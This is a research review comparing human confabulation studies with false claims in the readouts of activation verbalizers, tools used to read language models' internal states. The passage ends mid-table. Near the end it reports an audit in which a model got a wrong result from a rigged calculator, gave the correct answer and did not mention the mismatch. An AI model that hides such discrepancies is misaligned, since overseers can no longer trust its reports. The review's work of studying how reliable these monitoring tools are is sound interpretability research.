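Healthy people make many false alarms on word lists that James Deese devised in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. Participants hear words related to "sleep", such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", but never "sleep" itself, which researchers call the critical lure. They then recall the list, or pick out its words from a longer one. In Roediger and McDermott's two experiments, participants recalled the critical lure 40 and 55 per cent of the time.

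*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) describes two explanations for why listeners falsely remember "sleep". In the first, hearing the related words activates "sleep" in the listener's mind, either as a conscious thought or through automatic association, and the listener later mistakes this activation for having heard the word. The second, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people store a verbatim trace of an item's surface details and a separate trace of the gist, or general theme. The gist trace tends to last longer, and "sleep" fits the gist of the list. In this account, the listener need not have thought of "sleep" while hearing the list.

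False recognition seems to come from memory that is working normally. Brain scans tend to show overlapping activity during true and false recognition. Some researchers consider gist-based errors a side effect of a useful ability, since remembering themes lets people quickly recognise new items that fit, and people prone to these errors also tend to be more creative.

This makes the critical lure a poor test for confabulation. Amnesic patients may even mistake it for a list word less often than healthy people do, as Daniel Schacter, Mieke Verfaellie and Dan Pradere found in 1996. A patient who has forgotten most of the list has probably also forgotten much of its theme.

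False alarms to other new words may be more informative. Caetano and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people with a history of substance abuse but no neurological condition such as Korsakoff's syndrome. All but one of the studies that tested critical lures found no significant difference from healthy people. But most of the studies that counted errors on other new items, related or unrelated, found more in the substance-abuse group. For example, cannabis users in one study accepted critical lures at the normal rate but accepted more unrelated words. These people weren't confabulating patients, so the review is only indirect evidence about confabulation, but it suggests that a single "false memory score" would mix errors with different causes.

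Standard list-learning tests have a similar weakness. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod tested 16 amnesic patients, six of whom had acted on their confabulations (*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, 1996). One of the six had packed her suitcase and told a nurse she had to go and feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. She added no wrong words when she recalled the list. Another patient never confabulated in conversation and knew where she was and what day it was, but she added 37 wrong words. Most of them were items from other tests, some of which she had taken days before.

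As in the later Geneva study, the patients who acted on their confabulations added about as many wrong words as the others did. Among all the patients, those who added more wrong words also recalled more correct ones after a delay ($\rho = 0.76$) and did better when asked to produce words quickly ($\rho = 0.51$). Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search their damaged memories more widely and so bring up more words, both correct and wrong. This explanation makes sense for patients with little left to find, but it can't be true of people in general, because healthy people recall the most words and add very few wrong ones.

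### Judging where a memory came from

The first explanation of the "sleep" error is that listeners mistake their own thought for something they heard. It draws on work by Johnson and Carol Raye, who proposed in 1981 that people have to infer whether they perceived or imagined something from the qualities of the memory, because the memory doesn't directly record which it was. They called this inference reality monitoring. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. Someone who wonders whether they locked the door or only meant to might recall the cold key in their hand and conclude that they locked it.

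Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the idea in 1993 to source monitoring, which covers every judgement about where a memory came from. A person might decide which of two friends told them a story, or whether they said something aloud or only thought it. Most of these judgements are quick and depend on what the memory is like. Others take slower reasoning, such as realising that a friend can't have told them the story last week because the friend was abroad.

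These judgements can go wrong when an imagined scene is unusually vivid, when a real one has lost its detail, or when a person accepts too little detail as proof that something happened. On this account, confabulating patients mistake a thought, a plan or a story they have heard for an event in their own lives. Some clinical observations fit this account. Schnider, who prefers another explanation, notes that confabulating patients may recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them.

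In a typical reality-monitoring task, participants first see some items and produce others in their heads. They might read "salt and pepper" in full but complete "bread and b..." themselves. Later they see the second word of each pair, mixed with new words, and say whether they saw it, thought of it, or did neither.

The task gives one score for telling old words from new ones and another for identifying the origin of the old words. Researchers can calculate $d'$ for the second score too, by counting "I saw it" as a hit for words the participant saw and a false alarm for words the participant produced. The criterion measures how readily the participant attributes a memory to an outside source.

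A patient can recognize what she has learned but be unable to tell when she learned it. Schnider and colleagues had earlier studied a 62-year-old woman with a small stroke deep in the right side of her brain. She learned one list of words and then another an hour later. An hour after the second list, she could pick out the words she had learned from among new ones, but when they showed her a word from each list, she was completely unable to decide which she had learned first.

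Amnesic patients who don't confabulate often have difficulty with such judgements too, as do some people with frontal-lobe damage who have no obvious memory disorder. Nahum and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Johnson, Margaret O'Connor and Joseph Cantor in which a confabulating patient did no worse on source-memory tasks than patients who did not confabulate. One patient can't refute the theory, but the result does mean that a poor score on an ordinary source-memory task is weak evidence that a patient confabulates.

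### Filtering out memories that don't concern the present

Schnider starts from patients who act on their false ideas. The woman with the suitcase had once had a small boy to feed, so her memory may have been accurate, but she mistakenly treated it as a reason to act that morning. According to Schnider, a healthy brain constantly suppresses memories and thoughts that are irrelevant to the present, and these patients have lost that ability. He calls the ability orbitofrontal reality filtering, after the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes that seems to perform it.

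His group's main test is a continuous recognition task, which patients do at least twice. In the 1996 version, each patient watched a run of 120 pictures, one every 2.7 seconds. Eight pictures appeared six times each and 72 appeared once, in a mixed order. For every picture, the patient had to say whether it had already appeared in that run. A patient could make up to 40 hits and 80 false alarms.

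An hour later the patients did a second run with the same set of pictures, but different ones repeated. The examiner told them to forget about the first run and report only repeats within the current one. In the first run, patients could rely on familiarity, because a picture could only look familiar if it had appeared before. In the second, every picture looked familiar, so they had to sense whether the familiarity came from the last few minutes or from an hour ago. Schnider and colleagues scored the change with an index:

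$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{false alarms}_2}{\text{hits}_2} - \frac{\text{false alarms}_1}{\text{hits}_1}.$$

Subtracting the first run's ratio of false alarms to hits from the second run's removes much of the effect of a generally poor memory. Suppose an amnesic patient has 20 hits and 10 false alarms in both runs. The ratio is 0.5 each time, so the index is 0. If another patient has 30 hits in both runs but goes from 6 false alarms to 24, the index is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though this patient did much better than the amnesic patient on the first run.

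All the patients were severely amnesic, remembering at most four of 16 words after a delay. The first run didn't distinguish those who acted on their confabulations from the rest, and neither did similar tests with nonsense shapes and made-up words. Some confabulating patients scored in the normal range, which suggests they had no trouble storing new information.

Five of the six confabulating patients did the second run, and each had a higher index than any of the ten other amnesic patients or ten healthy people. The other amnesic patients did not differ from the healthy group. The three patients with the most severe confabulation had the largest indices, while a man who barely met the definition of confabulation had an index close to those of the other amnesic patients.

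The index does not fully separate sensitivity from criterion. If the first imaginary patient became readier to say yes in the second run, and scored 26 hits and 18 false alarms, $d'$ would stay at about 1.1 but the index would still rise to about 0.19. A four-run version of the task, published by Schnider and Radek Ptak in 1999, makes it less likely that confabulating patients merely become readier to say yes. Their false alarms rose steeply from run to run, but they detected about as many repeats as the other amnesic patients did. With a greater readiness to say yes, they should have detected more.

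Healthy people find the task easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave it to 19 healthy adults, with the second run immediately after the first. They wrongly called a picture a repeat 1 to 2 per cent of the time in the first run and 3 to 4 per cent in the second, when they also responded slightly more slowly. The confabulating patients failed even with an hour between runs, which should have made the task easier.

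Liverani and colleagues tested another idea about confabulation, that patients invent things to make their situation seem better. If they do, pleasant memories might pass the filter more easily. Half of the pictures were pleasant and half neutral, and the electrical signal that the researchers associate with filtering was equally strong for both. This is only indirect evidence against the idea, because the participants were healthy and had no misfortune to disguise.

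That signal appears over the front of the head about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture is shown. The differences associated with learning and recognition come later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain decides whether a memory concerns the present before the person consciously recognises what the memory is. This could explain why patients are so hard to persuade, since a memory would already feel current by the time they became aware of it, and they would have no reason to doubt it. But the timings come from healthy people, and Schnider describes the corresponding failure in patients as hypothetical.

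He connects the filter with extinction, the ability to learn that something no longer predicts a reward. Monkeys with damage to the same part of the frontal lobe are specifically impaired at extinction. The Geneva group had amnesic patients predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who acted on their confabulations learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching to the other face once the target stopped appearing where they expected it. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions made much the same mistake, because she went on expecting patients even though she never found any waiting.

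Patients' recovery also supports Schnider's account. When they stopped making extra false alarms, they stopped confabulating and knew again where they were and what day it was. In the 2012 Geneva study, Nahum and colleagues found that failure on the recognition and face tasks was strongly associated with acting on confabulations. False answers to questions were linked to more varied factors, including poor mental flexibility, a tendency to explain invented items, and only one of the two measures of filtering. Wrong words in list recall were not associated with any particular cognitive measure. So even if Schnider is right about patients who act on their false ideas, other patients may give false answers for other reasons.

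A high index doesn't prove that someone confabulates either. People with schizophrenia who were actively hallucinating also failed the task. Healthy people had milder trouble with an especially difficult version when they took a drug that raises dopamine, making more false alarms than they did on a drug that blocks it. The task separates confabulating patients from equally amnesic patients who don't confabulate, but it isn't a general diagnostic test for confabulation.

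### Searching memory and checking what comes back

Moscovitch's account starts with how people answer questions from memory. Some questions bring the answer to mind directly. Most people asked for the capital of France, for example, think of Paris. A question such as "What did you do two weekends ago?" usually requires a strategic search. People first work out a useful cue, perhaps by remembering that it was a holiday weekend. The cue then brings back a memory more or less automatically. That memory may be the wrong one, so people also have to check whether it answers the question and fits with what else they know. If it doesn't, they try another cue.

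Damage could affect the search, the verification, or both. If a poorly chosen cue brings back the wrong holiday, a person would ordinarily notice the mistake, but a patient whose verification fails reports that holiday as the answer. Moscovitch and Gilboa also distinguish a rapid, intuitive feeling that a memory is right from slower, more deliberate checking. HW, for example, could see that a four-month marriage and a 32-year-old child fitted badly together, but he still didn't reject the false claim.

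This account extends confabulation beyond events in the patient's own life. Moscovitch includes historical events, fairy tales and geography among the things patients confabulate about. In 1997, he and Brenda Melo gave patients cue words and asked them for related personal experiences and historical events. In 2006, Gilboa and colleagues asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Nahum and colleagues report that confabulating patients produced more wrong details in both studies.

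The story-telling result is hard to explain with Schnider's theory, since mistaking the past for the present would not obviously make someone get a fairy tale wrong. The result also suggests why confabulating patients can seem sound on general knowledge. Many of these questions in the Confabulation Battery, such as what happened in 1789, need only one fact. Retelling a story requires finding many details, putting them in order and keeping out details from similar stories. This takes much more searching and checking, so it might expose a weakness that single-fact questions don't.

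Retelling a story doesn't show whether the search or the check failed, though. Kan and colleagues (2010), in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation*, tried to isolate the check with the semantic illusion task, in which participants decide whether a statement is true. In the standard example, Moses takes two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Many people accept this even though they know it was Noah. The statement supplies almost everything needed to recall the right story, so participants have little searching to do and mainly have to notice that one detail doesn't match.

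Kan and colleagues varied how closely the wrong detail, or foil, resembled the right one. Moses is a closely related foil for Noah because both are Old Testament figures, while someone like Napoleon would be an unrelated foil. All groups accepted more false statements when the foil was closely related. Patients with and without confabulation both had more difficulty than healthy people rejecting related foils, but only the confabulating patients accepted unrelated foils more often than healthy people did.

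Kan and colleagues explain this with two processes for checking a retrieved memory. Accepting Moses is an ordinary mistake that brain damage makes more common, whereas accepting Napoleon seems to require a failure of a more basic check. A generally low criterion for accepting statements could also make patients accept unrelated foils, and testing this would require knowing how often the same patients accept true statements. But a low criterion should also make them accept more related foils, and both groups of patients had trouble with those.

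Tests of executive function, the control of attention, planning and behaviour, give less support to strategic retrieval. In mixed groups of brain-damaged people, those who do worse on these tests tend to confabulate more, which fits a failure of search and verification. But in the 1996 study, where all the patients had severe amnesia, those who acted on their confabulations did no worse than the others at producing words, producing designs, or naming the ink colour of words that spell a different colour. Later studies by the same group gave similar results. Moscovitch could fairly reply that none of these tests requires checking a memory, since a person listing words beginning with S only has to check their first letters. But that also means standard executive tests can't be used to confirm his account.

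### Three explanations for the same errors

The repeated picture task was meant to support Schnider's account, but the other two accounts can also explain its results. A patient who wrongly reports a repeat in the second run has a real memory of the picture and assigns it to the wrong run. Johnson would call this a failure of source monitoring, and Moscovitch would say the patient accepted a feeling of familiarity without checking it.

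Martha Turner, Lisa Cipolotti and Tim Shallice repeated Schnider's task with three patients who had had aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery. In *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (2010), they argued that a failure of reality monitoring explained the patients' confabulation better than temporal context confusion did. On that view, patients mix up two runs of pictures because they have a wider difficulty in telling what a memory represents. The patient with the suitcase would have had the same difficulty with a dream or a plan as with a memory from decades ago.

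Schnider can accept that his patients confuse thoughts with events, because his account predicts it. He argues that a healthy brain stores a passing fantasy together with a sign that it was only a fantasy. If the filter fails, the brain stores the thought as if it were a real event, and the patient later remembers it as one. On this view, the failed filter causes errors of reality monitoring, whereas Turner and colleagues consider reality monitoring the more basic problem. Finding both kinds of error in the same three patients can't show which causes the other. A patient who failed one task and passed the other would be much more informative.

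Schnider also denies that his task is a source-memory test. He accepts that the two are similar, since some source-memory tests also require people to accept items from one stage and reject those from another. But he argues that source-memory tests take conscious effort, activate a different part of the frontal lobe (towards the top and side), and don't predict which patients will act on their confabulations. The last point is the weakest of the three, because the 1997 study he cites for it, by Johnson and colleagues, had only one confabulating patient.

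Schnider disagrees with Gilboa about what patients fail to check. Gilboa's group used a task in which people must notice that a picture resembles one they saw earlier but is not identical to it. In healthy people, this task produces an electrical signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, the same period as the filtering signal, but in the opposite direction. Schnider concludes that the brain has separate checks for whether a memory matches the past and whether it concerns the present. The recordings support this distinction, but they come from healthy people, so they don't show which check has failed in patients.

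Some of the dispute may arise because researchers chose different patients. Moscovitch and Melo classified patients by their false statements, while Schnider selected patients who acted on theirs. But Gilboa and colleagues also selected patients by their inappropriate acts and still came to favour strategic retrieval, so the choice of patients can't explain the whole disagreement.

The researchers agree more about the repeated picture task than about its explanation. Liverani and colleagues count the study by Gilboa's group among those confirming that the task is a marker of this kind of confabulation. Of these tasks, it has the best evidence for separating patients who act on their confabulations from equally amnesic patients who don't. The semantic illusion task might do something similar for general knowledge if the examiner looks at unrelated foils, but the evidence comes from a single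 study. Critical lures, wrong words in list recall and errors in the first run of pictures all measure memory mistakes that people can make without confabulating.

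## How far do verbalizers' false statements resemble human confabulation?

Adapting a memory test for verbalizers only makes sense if verbalizers make the kind of error the test detects. Most of the evidence comes from NLAs, where researchers have compared readouts with the text. In the NLAs they examined, most specific claims are false, but the false claims usually stay close to the topic, as many human memory errors do.

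### What NLAs get wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean historical records. They used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to pick out the claims in each readout that could be checked against the text, judge whether the text supported them, and sort them by how specific they were. For example, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, a claim that the text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong concerns an entity, and a supposed quotation is a detail.

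Claims about themes were true most often. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who later ran their own experiments on NLAs, give the rates from this analysis as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for entities and 24 per cent for details. Even the claims about themes were therefore wrong about one time in three. The gap between entities and details may not mean much, because Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

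One false claim was that the Korean passage refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. These are the real official annals of the Joseon dynasty, and a passage about Korean historical records could easily have cited them, but this one didn't. The readout has the right gist and a wrong detail that fits it, much as people who hear "bed", "rest" and "dream" later falsely remember hearing "sleep". The verbalizer had probably already learned the title. The sample text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print to illustrate the warm start mentions the annals by their English name. If the activation held something like "Korean court records" but no title, the verbalizer may have supplied the most famous title.

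Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a similar example from an NLA for the open model Qwen3-8B. The text is an announcement for an event run by a Korean language programme, where the winner gets Cornell gift cards. The readout describes a student organisation at UC Berkeley promoting a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. It has the language, the university setting and the purpose of the event roughly right, but both universities are wrong. The text breaks off at "raise awareness of", and the readout is nearly right in giving the last words as "the awareness of".

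Some invented details may contain traces of the real ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show a readout of a sentence about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout correctly describes the sentence as revealing someone's real name, but it gives that name first as Kristopher Ellis, then changes the surname to Gellell, and then gives the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look somewhat like Grizzell, so the verbalizer may have read part of the spelling from the activation and made up the rest, though one example can't establish that.

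### Does training make the claims truer?

Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used a judge model to split each readout into claims and compare the claims with the text. They measured assertion risk, the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support.

| NLA | Study | Claims that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 36% of themes, 72% of entities, 76% of details |
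| Qwen2.5-7B | Lek and colleagues | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Lek and colleagues | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Lek and colleagues | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Lek and colleagues | 76% |

The figures for the open models probably overstate how much the verbalizers invent. A correct claim about what the target model is planning, like the rabbit in the carrot couplet, would presumably count as unsupported because the text doesn't contain it. Even a mostly false readout can also identify the text it came from. A second judge, which saw only the readout, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

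Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly. They also found that the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones, so one might have expected training to reduce false claims.

Lek and colleagues reran the same recipe on three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and assertion risk rose during training on all three, by up to 11 percentage points. They also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but half of that index counts writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences. The two groups used different models, texts and judges, so it isn't clear whether the Claude NLAs avoid the problem. Neither group found that ordinary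 training makes false claims rarer.

### Starting a verbalizer on falsehoods

During the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model reading some text would be thinking. Zhang and Turner changed those guesses to see how much the finished NLA depends on them. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. With normal guesses, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, a little below Anthropic's 0.75.

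In their simplest experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its readouts the same way, though Qwen's activations almost certainly did not encode that opinion. Reinforcement learning then removed the sentence from every readout in fewer than 100 steps, or 12 per cent of the run. Zhang and Turner explain that readouts can't exceed 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. The verbalizer earns more reward if it uses those tokens for words that vary.

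They then made the addition harder to separate from the rest. Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, for example by likening an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of readouts mentioning Carthage fell to 9 per cent after 100 steps of reinforcement learning and to 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end of training, two readouts in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but neither expressed affection for it, and one was about Carthage College.

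In the third experiment, which is the most relevant to confabulation, Zhang and Turner told Claude to write false statements related to the text. When the text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, which are Latin American textile pictures, Claude claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. But not everything it wrote was false, and it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly.

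After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 from these guesses, against 0.61 from normal ones. Reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap but hardly made the verbalizer more truthful. Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to be lenient, scored the claims in readouts of 1,000 new texts. "Plausible" here means true of the text.

| Warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
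|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False guesses | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

So an NLA can do almost as well at its training task while making about a tenth as many true claims. The NLA with the normal start also became much less truthful as it trained, which agrees with what Lek and colleagues found on the same model.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for how such false readouts can still allow good reconstruction. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction quality. Earlier research had found that removing a readout's final paragraph, which describes the last token, ruins reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on that final paragraph alone, its reconstruction score still reached 0.67.

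The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. If Claude invents different things for different texts, the reconstructor can learn which inventions go with which activations. If a readout mentioned Portuguese fishing villages for every text about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could still identify the subject. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model learns its teacher's favourite animal from the numbers the teacher prefers.

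A LessWrong post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, gives some support to the second explanation. In an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Replacing them with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.07, so the reconstructor was evidently using the false names. This is a single author's preliminary result from an NLA with an FVE of only about 0.41, but the same test on Anthropic's public NLAs showed an even larger difference.

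In a quick follow-up to the Carthage experiments, an NLA was first trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It was very bad at this, but after reinforcement learning it reached an FVE of 0.67, about the same as a normal NLA. Its "quotations" were invented but loosely related to the text. For a text about paleo recipes, it made up a passage about a paleo cookbook. For a passage of Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it produced old-fashioned prose about friendship, matching the tone but not the theme.

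All these experiments used one small, fairly old model and a small set of documents, and larger models may behave differently. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims than any of Zhang and Turner's. But its FVE is 0.61, lower than theirs, so the comparison supports their conclusion that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth.

### With a question and without one

Clinicians distinguish confabulations that a question provokes from those that patients offer unprompted. Verbalizers seem to divide the same way, since an activation oracle answers questions and an NLA describes an activation without being asked a question.

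Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them on questions and answers. In one test, on a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave an unrelated explanation about brand names, saying that users had chosen "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds. This resembles a patient's answer to the question about Marilyn Monroe's father. A question about why something happened implies that there is a reason, and the oracle supplied one.

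The researchers find such errors harder to interpret in an oracle than in an NLA, because an oracle can build a plausible answer from the question. They make the same point about the Opus conversation in which the model switched to Russian. If they had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, it could have answered yes based on the question alone. The NLA's readout is better evidence because it mentioned Russian without any such hint.

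In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took activations from Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each with a name, age, sex, main complaint and one clinical finding. Three verbalizers trained to answer questions, including an activation oracle, fabricated the patient's name in 87 to 99 per cent of cases and gave the right name in at most 9 per cent.

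In Zhao and colleagues' own system, an inverter (a verbalizer trained to write out the original text) reconstructs the text without seeing the question. A separate model then answers the question from that reconstruction. This system fabricated names in only 6 to 10 per cent of cases, but it gave the right name in at most 3 per cent, because it mostly avoided false names by giving no name.

The difference is large, but the lack of a question may not fully explain it. The inverter was trained differently from the other verbalizers, and the model that answered the questions could presumably detect when the inverted text contained no name. A fairer comparison would test the same verbalizer with and without a question.

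*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that training oracles on Pan and colleagues' dataset may also directly reward guessing, because activations often don't contain the answers to its questions. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, on ordinary texts, the question-trained verbalizers answered at least 99.9 per cent of the questions.

However, oracles sometimes fail by reporting that there is no answer instead of inventing one. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes tests on 16 runs in which the target model had already written its recommendation, so a good oracle should have been able to report it. The oracle was right in 2 of the 16 when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. Both scores were below the 10 or so that the experimenters had set as a pass. In an earlier version of the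 test, most of the failures were reports that there was no answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could move their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The wording can evidently affect whether an oracle finds information that is present, as well as whether it makes things up.

NLAs also get a cue from their prompt. The verbalizer receives the same prompt each time, which asks for four or five snippets of text about the activation. The prompt can't suggest Russian or Korea, but it asks for that much description even when the activation holds little information.

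The warm start's instructions also invited Claude to include examples from the text and required it to finish with the text's last words. Claude could quote accurately because it could see the text, but the verbalizer learned the same style from activations alone, and the style lasts through training. A verbalizer that has recovered only "silly verse" still tends to write in a format that includes quotations, which may explain why the readout of the carrot couplet contains a header, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with rhymes, neither of which was in the text.

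The Carthage experiments show that training can remove a habit that wastes tokens, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a format that leaves room for varied and useful words. So it seems fair to treat an NLA's choice of topic as unprompted, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do. Its quotations and names are more like prompted answers, because the format calls for them every time.

Some patients act on their confabulations, like the woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy. A verbalizer does nothing comparable, because it only produces text, and only when someone runs it. The evidence for the repeated picture task is strongest in these patients, so failing a version of the task wouldn't show that a verbalizer has the same disorder.

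### Plausible errors and bizarre ones

An NLA's false claims also resemble Bonhoeffer's momentary confabulations, which seemed to fill a gap in memory. Some resemble classes of confabulation in Dalla Barba and colleagues' study. Patients sometimes gave a well-known public event in place of the right one, much as the Korean readout gave a well-known chronicle where the text named none. Patients also confused related events or family members, as the Cornell readout confused universities. Bizarre answers were very rare in the patients, and most of the Opus NLA's false claims had some connection to the text.

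The resemblance is weaker in what causes the false statements. Many momentary confabulations are real memories put in the wrong place or time, like C's claim that he had recently married. A verbalizer has no personal past. It may misplace something from its training data, as perhaps happened with the chronicle, but nobody can tell from the readout alone. Bonhoeffer's patients seemed to confabulate to cover embarrassment, whereas a verbalizer fills gaps because it was trained to write at a certain length and in a certain style.

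Healthy people also make errors that fit the gist. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure for collecting such errors, in which non-experts answer technical questions from memory. Its example answer about an American retirement account includes a flat 15 per cent tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from age 65. Both details are wrong, but the vocabulary is entirely financial. These answers count as provoked confabulations under the procedure, which is a looser use of the term than most clinicians'.

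The memory research gives little reason to treat gist errors as a sign of confabulation. Amnesic patients may make fewer of them than healthy people, and in Kan and colleagues' study only responses to unrelated foils distinguished the confabulating patients. The *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is closer to a related foil, like Moses for Noah. A high rate of such errors makes a verbalizer unreliable, but claims with no connection to the text would be a better sign of something like clinical confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some claims like that, though most false claims had some connection to the text.

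Verbalizers don't always do better on gist than on detail. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, the activation oracle scored 0.38 on questions about a text's gist and 0.47 on questions about its details. The other question-trained verbalizers showed the same pattern. This may be because a narrow question reveals more of its answer. The medical summaries suggest that "detail" covers very different things. The question-trained verbalizers got the patient's sex right at least 99 per cent of the time and the age within two years about a third of the time, but almost never recovered the clinical finding. Sex has two common options and a name has thousands, so a verbalizer needs much less information to get the sex right.

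Verbalizers also contradict themselves, as patients do, but they don't seem to handle it the same way. The patient HW invented an adoption to reconcile his short marriage with his grown-up children. The readout about Jonn Hart gives three incompatible names in a row without reconciling them. The names look more like separate guesses at the same missing word than a defense of a false belief.

### Where the comparison fails

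Unlike a confabulating patient, who reports on their own memory, a verbalizer reports on another system. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, but it receives only one activation and also draws on its own knowledge and training. A closer human comparison might be a relative who speaks for a patient and has to guess what the patient is thinking.

A false readout can have several causes. The target model may have been wrong, as when it represented an English-speaking user as Russian, and the verbalizer may have reported that error accurately. The activation may lack the information, or the verbalizer may fail to read what is there. Accurately reporting the target model's error would be a success for the verbalizer, whereas a patient who faithfully reports a false belief is still confabulating, because the memory and the report belong to the same person.

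Another difference is that a patient can remember earlier interviews, whereas separate runs of a verbalizer share no memory. Dalla Barba and colleagues' patients often confabulated on the same questions a year later. If the same claim appears in ten readouts, each run produced it without recalling the others, either from something in the activations or from a bias in the verbalizer's weights, which are the same every time. Repetition is therefore more informative than it is in a patient, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat it as a sign of reliability, but it doesn't rule out an error caused by such a bias.

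For the same reason, a researcher can't confront a verbalizer with its mistake as Moscovitch's interviewer confronted HW. Adding the objection to the prompt gives the verbalizer a new input. Its reply would show how it responds to that input, not whether it believed the original claim.

Unlike a patient who confabulates, an NLA's verbalizer is trained with a reward for statements that let a reconstructor rebuild the activation, so training can preserve a false name that helps the reconstructor. Changing the reward seems to change how much the verbalizer makes up. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor's single best guess with a model of all the activations that might fit a readout. The new reconstructor gets a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and the verbalizer is rewarded more when its text helps remove the noise. On the three models they retrained, the finished NLAs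 had an assertion risk of 61 to 73 per cent, compared with 78 to 84 per cent with the usual reward, and were about as useful for answering questions.

Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the runs may have contributed. Most claims also still failed the check. But a patient's confabulation has no comparable setting to adjust. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims more directly by penalising them, although the readouts became vague when the penalty applied throughout training.

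Clinicians rely on relatives and records to establish the facts. Researchers have a better way to check claims about the text, because they can look up exactly what the target model read. They have no such record of what the model was thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their analysis of confabulation covers only claims about the text. Even if 64 per cent of thematic claims about texts are true, the rate for claims about a model's motives could be different.

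Other methods can sometimes provide evidence about whether a readout is accurate. In one audit, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much different internal features contributed to an output. The graphs also indicated that the model had relied mainly on its earlier answer. The readouts also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The graphs support the claim about the earlier answer much more directly than that interpretation of the model's intentions.

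Researchers can also rerun a model with one thing changed, which clinicians can't do with a patient. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to the right option thirty times and then to a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the misleading mark. If it then answered correctly, the mark had caused the error. They could therefore score readouts against the cause of the model's answer as well as against the text.

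The NLAs' scores on this test stopped improving after 100 steps, and none of the changes to the training recipe helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If they are right, a readout that correctly identifies the mark as the cause could still be a guess.

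## Whose knowledge is the verbalizer reporting?

A verbalizer can report something true that it didn't get from the activation. In source-monitoring tests, people judge where their own memories came from. Nothing in a verbalizer's readout shows where its statements came from, so the experimenter has to make that judgement.

Suppose the target model is given a sentence about a woman called Alice, and the verbalizer correctly reports that she comes from Ireland. The answer could have come from any of four sources.

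| Source | How it could produce "Ireland" | Control |
|---|---|---|
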